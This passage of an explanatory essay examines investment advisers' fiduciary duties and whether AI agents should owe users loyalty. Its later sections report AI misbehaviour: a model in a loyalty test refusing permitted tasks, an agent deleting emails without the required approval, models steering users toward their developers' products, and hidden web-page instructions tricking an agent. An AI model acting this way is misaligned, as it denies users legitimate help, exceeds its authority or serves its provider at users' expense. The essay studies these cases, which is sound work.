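None of these experiments tested a robo-adviser, and guessing the value of coins in a jar is very different from investing for retirement. The 2005 result applies only in part, because a warning doesn't make a program feel freer to exaggerate, though it might have that effect on the managers who set the program's cash level. The guessers' trouble in deciding how far to discount biased advice seems more relevant. A shadow commission has an advantage over the experiment's warning because it gives the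 client an estimate of the loss.

The 2014 result may matter more, because a robo-adviser's managers choose which conflicts to build in. Disclosure can then work even if few clients read it, provided that journalists and competitors do. Something like this happened in 2015, when criticism of Schwab's brochure preceded the changes to its fees. But Schwab also replaced a fairly frank description of its conflict with one that the SEC found misleading.

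### The SEC's attempt to go beyond disclosure

In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring firms to remove some conflicts rather than just disclose them. The proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (August 9, 2023), covered advisers and brokers when they dealt with investors using technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment behaviour or outcomes. That included managing a client's account automatically, as robo-advisers do. Like Ji, the SEC worried that software could spread a conflict to many clients at once.

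A firm would have had to take three steps:

1. Evaluate the technology, including by testing it, to see whether it took the firm's interests into account. Any weight at all on the firm's revenue would count as a conflict.
2. Determine whether the conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's.
3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

The SEC gave examples of which conflicts it would allow and which it would not. A program that considers the fee an adviser would earn from an investment creates a conflict, but the adviser need not remove it if the outcome for the client is at least as good as it would be if the program ignored the fee. If the program rejects investments with acceptable returns because they would earn the adviser too little, the firm has put its own interests ahead of the client's. It could then take the fee out of the program or give more weight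 to the client's interests until the bias disappeared.

A firm could find out which case it was in by comparing the program's output with and without the firm's interests factored in. Ji's shadow commission requires much the same comparison, but Ji would have had the firm publish the result, while the SEC would have had it correct the program and keep records for examiners. The SEC considered requiring a standardised disclosure only as an alternative.

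The proposal also covered unintended bias. A model trained on data that includes the firm's profits might start recommending products that earn the firm more, even if no one programmed it to. Ji's rule would probably require only the ordinary, vaguer disclosure of this bias. The SEC's proposal would have made the firm responsible for conflicts it should have identified, and a firm that couldn't tell whether its program put the firm's interests ahead of its clients' would generally have had to treat it as though it did.

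Firms would still have made the initial judgment themselves, so the proposal would not have solved the problem of self-reporting. But a firm like Schwab could no longer have defended its cash level by improving its disclosures. It would have had to show that the level did not put its revenue ahead of its clients' returns.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*, a group of financial trade associations called the plan "unnecessary, inadequately reasoned, and fatally flawed" and asked the SEC to withdraw it. The Insured Retirement Institute, another industry group, objected that the plan's compliance burdens were broad and prescriptive, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

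The complaint about breadth is partly justified. The definition of technology included the financial models that advisers routinely build to evaluate a company. If such a model showed the adviser's potential fee, the firm would have had to assess and document a conflict even when the fee made no difference to its advice. A narrower rule for programs that choose clients' portfolios could have dealt with Schwab's conduct at less cost.

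The objection that the proposed rule was unnecessary is harder to accept. The *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* by Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, presented the rule as building on existing legal standards, and the SEC had punished Schwab without any new rule. But it punished Schwab for misleading clients. If Schwab had fully explained the cash level and its cost, and clients had agreed to it, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, while the proposed rule would still have covered that situation.

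The SEC (2025) posted its withdrawal of the proposal, along with 13 others, on June 12, 2025, effective June 17. It gave no reason specific to this proposal, saying only that it did not intend to adopt the rules and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act later. Paul Atkins, Gensler's successor, came closest to explaining the decision nine days before the announcement, in testimony to Congress quoted in Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers*. He promised to consider "how rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build." The withdrawal left the ordinary fiduciary duty in place.

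### Who can enforce the duty

Clients can do little to enforce the federal duty themselves. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors, Inc. v. Lewis* (1979), a shareholder in a real estate investment trust sued the trust's adviser, alleging among other things that it had charged excessive fees and made the trust buy poor securities from an affiliated company. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that Congress had expressly allowed such suits in its other securities laws of the period but not in the Advisers Act.

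Justice Byron White answered in dissent that courts already allowed damages under a securities-fraud provision with very similar wording. Every federal appeals court to consider the question had also allowed damages under the Advisers Act, and the SEC supported the shareholder.

The majority left clients one remedy. Under Section 215, they can ask a court to cancel a contract that violates the Act and can recover what they paid under it, minus the value of what they received. They can't recover investment losses. A client whose robo-adviser charges no advisory fee may therefore recover almost nothing, because she lost money through lower returns rather than through a fee the court could refund.

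Three Schwab clients sued under state law instead. In *Barbiero et al. v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2021), they accused the company of self-dealing and sought to represent everyone in the same position. They said the cash had cost investors up to $500 million in market gains, InvestmentNews reported. Their claims included breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition under California law.

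On June 7, 2022, a federal judge permanently dismissed the case, according to Mealey's (2022), a legal news service. The judge relied on the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars most large class actions that allege deception under state law in connection with trades in nationally listed securities. The SEC announced its settlement with Schwab six days later.

The clients appealed, arguing that any deception was not material to a decision to buy or sell securities. On June 16, 2023, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously rejected that argument in *Lauren Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc*. Clients' money could go only into cash or into funds covered by the 1998 law, so a complaint about too much cash was also a complaint about too few trades in those funds. It did not matter that Schwab's program made the trades, because it made them on the clients'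 behalf. The decision is not binding precedent, and the judges did not decide whether Schwab had breached its duty.

The 1998 law still lets a client sue alone under state law, but few people would go to court over $250 a year. Clients can also bring a class action under the federal securities-fraud rules, but they must then prove intent or something close to it. The SEC had to prove only negligence against Schwab's advisers, and it recovered $187 million for clients whose own lawsuit recovered nothing. When small losses are spread across many accounts, clients therefore depend heavily on the SEC choosing to enforce the adviser's duty of loyalty.

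## Should AI agents owe their users the same duties?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multistep tasks for a user, such as buying, booking or trading. Like a robo-adviser, it can do the job carelessly or favour the company that offers it. But robo-adviser firms register with regulators and accept that they are fiduciaries, while most companies that offer AI agents do neither. The Advisers Act may still cover those companies, depending on whether they meet its 1940 definition of an investment adviser.

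### What the Advisers Act already covers

The U.S. Code defines an investment adviser as any person in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. A "person" can be a human or a company, so an AI developer can be an adviser even though its software can't. The definition covers advice given directly or "through publications or writings," which would include much financial journalism, so Congress excluded publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation."

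In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how far this exclusion reaches. The SEC had tried to stop Christopher Lowe from selling investment newsletters after revoking his firm's adviser registration. The Court ruled for Lowe because Congress meant to regulate people "who provide personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns," and Lowe sold the same newsletter to everyone. To qualify for the exclusion, a publication also had to offer disinterested commentary rather than promotion, and its issues could not be timed to market events. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but read the exclusion much more narrowly.

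Suppose a user asks a general-purpose chatbot whether a company's shares look expensive and gets a general analysis. The answer resembles Lowe's newsletter because it ignores her circumstances, although it is hard to call something written on request for one reader a publication of "regular circulation." If she adds that she is 35, has $10,000 to invest and owes $5,000 on a credit card, and the chatbot tells her what to buy based on those facts, the advice is personalised in the sense the Court described.

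Weaker tailoring may not be enough. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a case against Seeking Alpha, an investment research service. Subscribers could link their portfolios to it and receive alerts about the shares they held, according to Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha*. But a service that only selects which of its standard share ratings each subscriber sees tailors its advice less than a chatbot that bases its recommendation on a user's debts. Mondaq (2024) described the decision as reassuring for services with customisable features but warned operators of automatic trading platforms to remain careful.

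The chatbot's developer would have two other defences. It could argue that its business is answering questions of every kind, not advising on securities, and, if the chatbot is free, that nobody paid for the advice. The SEC has long held that expecting a profit can count as compensation, according to K&L Gates' *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition*. In *SEC v. Amah* (2026), however, a federal appeals court threw out a finding of liability because the trial judge appeared to have accepted the SEC's reading without assessing it, the National Law Review reported. It sent the case back for a proper analysis of the statute, so the status of free advice remains uncertain. The second defence is weaker for a developer that charges a monthly subscription.

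### Agents that trade in a brokerage account

A trading agent is closer to a robo-adviser. If it picks shares to suit the user and its developer charges for the service, the developer looks much like an adviser under *Lowe*. The developer might also be a broker, which the law defines as someone in the business of "effecting securities transactions for the account of others." *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, warned that either label could apply, depending on the tool's features. An agent that only places the orders its user has chosen gives no advice, but its developer would still have to consider whether it was acting as a broker.

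The law is clearest when a registered firm uses the agent itself. The firm owes its usual duties, and Debevoise thinks it risks breaching the duty of care if it follows the AI's suggestions blindly. The harder case arises when a brokerage lets its customers connect an agent made by another company. Robinhood began doing this in the weeks before June 23, 2026, according to Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*

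On that date, seven House Democrats wrote to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, noted that the brokerages' disclosures deny any control or supervision of the agents. The AI firms, meanwhile, had operated largely outside securities regulation. The letter put 13 questions to the SEC, including these:

- When must an agent's developer register as an adviser or broker?
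- Must the developer act in the user's best interest and disclose its conflicts?
- Does a brokerage keep all its own obligations when the customer brings the agent?
- Does the SEC have enough authority, or must Congress act?

The members also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest, and asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by August 13. That is weak evidence of a refusal, since agencies often answer such letters late or privately. According to the blog, Atkins said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy. This principle is sound, but it doesn't settle who deployed an agent that one company built, another allowed on its platform and the customer switched on.

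### The case for a duty of loyalty

The Advisers Act does not protect a user whose agent books an overpriced hotel, because a hotel room is not a security. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, August 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes a duty of loyalty that could cover such cases. One of its examples is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other websites without the user leaving Amazon's app. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. The brief does not show that the agent favours Amazon, only that users would struggle to find out whether it does.

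A fiduciary duty for AI agents would bind the developers that train the models and the deployers that offer agents to users, because the software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. For robo-advisers, the duty already falls on the firm rather than the software.

The brief argues that disclosure alone would not protect users, because it works only for people with the time and skill to evaluate it and somewhere else to go. An agent's user may also never see the options it rejected, and may have allowed it to act without asking her. She is worse placed than a robo-adviser's client, who can at least look at her portfolio and see how much of it is in cash. The brief therefore proposes four obligations for developers and deployers:

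1. Disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Ensure that the agent does not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain her consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

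The disclosure obligation resembles the one advisers already meet through their brochures. The ban on harmful steering goes further than an adviser's ordinary duty and is closer to the SEC's 2023 proposal.

The common law of agency already requires people who act for others to be loyal to them. But according to the brief, courts probably would not extend this duty to AI companies, because agency requires the principal to control the agent directly, and a user does not control a developer. The brief therefore recommends that Congress pass a statute modelled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal pension law, rather than on the Advisers Act. Under ERISA, a company is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An AI company would similarly owe loyalty while its agent carried out a user's task, but not in the rest of its business.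 This suits general-purpose AI better than the Advisers Act's definition, because the company couldn't escape the duty by showing that it mostly does something else.

### The AI AGENT Act

In June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft U.S. Senate bill with similar duties, though its stated purpose is to promote competition. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would let people use agents of their choice on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* explains that they would no longer have to use the platform's own agent. In a summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) said that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner."

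Under the June draft, an agent may not manage a user's purchases or accounts in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her foreseeable harm, or departs from her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It must also record its actions in real time, show her the records on request, and not use her data for advertising.

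The company behind the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, which could later revoke its registration. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. This matters because a biased agent may take only a few dollars from each of many people.

The draft imposes these duties on the agent, the approach the Stanford brief rejects. The company must take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, but the draft attributes their violations to the company only when they form a "pattern or practice." Yet another clause seems to let the FTC strike off a company whose agent has broken a duty even once. The loyalty clause has a similar flaw because it bans benefiting the *agent*. Software gains nothing when it books a partner's hotel, so the ban would be clearer if it named the company.

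Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, according to the U.S. Senate record, though the Stanford brief still called it a discussion draft in August. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analyzed the introduced bill and described the same main elements as in the June draft, including the duties of care and loyalty, the records, FTC registration and a ban on waiver. The firm reported that the bill was pending in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

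The June draft differs most from Ji in banning waiver. Ji treated fiduciary duties as defaults that an informed client can relax. Under the June draft, no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive, limit or modify the agent's duties. The Advisers Act falls between the two, since a client can accept a particular conflict but can't give up the fiduciary relationship.

| | Advisers Act | Stanford proposal | AI AGENT Act, June draft |
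|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The advisory firm | Developers and deployers | The agent, with its provider liable for patterns of violations |
| What it covers | Advice about securities | Tasks that users delegate, starting with fields such as health and finance | Tasks on large online platforms |
| Whether consent can excuse a conflict | Yes, after full and fair disclosure | Not stated for harmful steering | No |

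Warner's approach makes sense for products whose terms almost nobody reads. It would prevent some reasonable bargains, such as a free agent that openly favours one retailer, but perhaps fewer than it seems. A user could still tell her agent to shop only at that retailer, because the duties depend partly on her directions. It is less clear whether a company could justify a more expensive purchase by arguing that the agent was free.

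### Divided loyalties and vague interests

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen made the best-known case against such duties in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They were responding to the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal that companies such as Facebook should owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they hold. Khan and Pozen pointed out that these companies' directors already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. A company that makes most of its money from targeted advertising would have to be loyal to users whose interests conflict with that business. Khan and Pozen feared that courts would resolve this conflict by imposing only a weak duty, which would make the companies look trustworthy and reduce support for stronger measures such as antitrust enforcement.

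One reply is that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statute can put users' interests first where the two conflict. The Stanford brief adds that companies in health care and finance already manage both sets of obligations. Schwab, for instance, has shareholders and owes duties to its advisory clients. But its cash allocations show that the temptation to put profit ahead of clients remains strong even under an established duty. Khan and Pozen's objection is most persuasive for agents that depend on advertising and much less so for those that charge their users. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees, which would reduce the conflict.

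Critics can also object that "best interest" means little outside finance. An adviser can compare investments by cost, risk and expected return, but people want different things from a hotel. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than she expected.

An AI agent's loyalty is easier to judge than the quality of its choices. Suppose (with invented figures) that an agent can book a room at $200 a night or one at $240 from a partner that pays the agent's provider a 10% commission. Over three nights, the partner's room costs the user $120 more and earns the provider $72. Reasonable people could disagree about which room is better, but a regulator doesn't have to settle that to judge loyalty. If the agent picks the more expensive room only when the commission is available, the provider has put its own interests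 first.

### Hidden breaches and honest mistakes

Someone still has to look for the bias. The Stanford brief concedes that users usually can't see this kind of steering and lose too little to sue over it. Schwab's clients had the same problem. The brief recommends that companies report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage. The action records in Warner's draft would also help, but they might show the hotel the agent booked and omit the cheaper one it passed over. Regulators would need to run the same request many times with and without the commission, the kind of comparison behind Ji's shadow commission.

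A duty of loyalty would not help with mistakes that nobody profits from. According to the Stanford brief, an AI security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that her agent had deleted emails even though she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. A duty of care is more relevant, but a company can act prudently and still offer an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not divide the losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill also does not settle who pays when an outsider hides instructions in a web page and tricks the agent into buying something.

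Open-source agents make it harder to decide who owes these duties. The researcher was using OpenClaw, which anyone can run. Under Warner's June draft, a person who operates an agent for herself is its provider, so a user in a similar case might be responsible for her own protection.

### Contract instead of a statute

Companies could also promise loyalty without waiting for Congress. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, recommends contracts that list specific duties, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosure. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could make these promises even if the model's developer would not. Greenwood cites suppliers of legal software, which often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent because lawyers could otherwise lose the privilege that protects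 their clients' communications.

Specific promises are easier to test than a general duty to act in someone's best interest, but ordinary consumers, unlike law firms, mostly can't insist on them. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly accepted duties of loyalty or care. A company can also rewrite its terms, as Betterment did when it disclaimed liability for missed tax losses. The SEC could object to that change because Betterment already owed its clients a fiduciary duty. A company bound only by contract doesn't owe that duty.

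### Testing agents for loyalty

Greenwood also tested whether a model would follow such a contract. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a list of duties and a user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. The model responded to 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and seven involving businesses. Seven automated checks tested for particular behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase, and a second language model judged whether each response matched what a loyal agent should do.

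The judge passed all seven business responses and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. Greenwood classed the seven failures as refusals of permitted tasks. The model refused to estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic on the grounds that valuations were outside its authority. It also declined to recommend a restaurant, apparently because it treated a list of approved sellers as a list of everything it could discuss. One of the seven is debatable, because the model refused to generate a credit report on a named man for a bank, and a careful human might have refused too. Still, the pattern suggests that companies worried about liability could produce agents that avoid breaching their duties by doing very little.

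The results reveal less about loyalty. The check for conflicts of interest applied in only three scenarios, and the model passed all three. In another scenario, a user asked which project management tool to sign up for, and a loyal agent should have disclosed a referral commission. The model refused to help with subscriptions, and the conflict check was recorded as not applicable. More importantly, the model had instructions to be loyal in the test, while the danger in practice is that a company's instructions or training will push it toward disloyalty.

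Esben Kran and colleagues tested for that kind of bias in *DarkBench* (2025), which put 660 prompts to models from five companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The prompts covered six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One was favouring the developer's own products, and some models did this. The study tested chatbots' answers rather than agents' purchases, but an agent built on a biased model could act on the same preference.

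### Bias that nobody programmed

A model's answers can't show whether its developer intended the bias. The developer might have rewarded the model for promoting its products, or the model might have picked up the preference from marketing material in its training data. Foster and Sherman raised a similar concern about trading agents, whose training data may favour certain companies or investments.

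This makes it harder to defend Ji's decision to limit the shadow commission to deliberate conflicts, which Ji justified by arguing that nobody could measure the others. The limit was reasonable for a robo-adviser with a written rule about how much cash to hold. With a trained model, a company can measure some biases without knowing where they came from. For example, it can swap the names of its own product and a rival's, leave the prices and features the same, and count how often the recommendation changes.

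The measurement is less exact than Ji's because an engineer can delete a rule from a robo-adviser and run it again, but can't easily produce the model that would have existed without the biased training data. The test also misses preferences that don't depend on a name. But it weakens the excuse that the effect can't be known.

Intent matters for punishment, since a company that trains its agent to overcharge people deserves a larger fine than one that failed to notice a bias. But intent is a poor test of whether a company must act on a bias. Under Ji's rule, a company would be better off training on sales data and not checking what the model had learned than writing its preference down. The SEC's 2023 proposal avoided this by holding firms responsible for conflicts they should have identified. That standard would require a company to test its AI agent for bias towards itself and its partners,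 and to correct any it found, even if nobody intended it.
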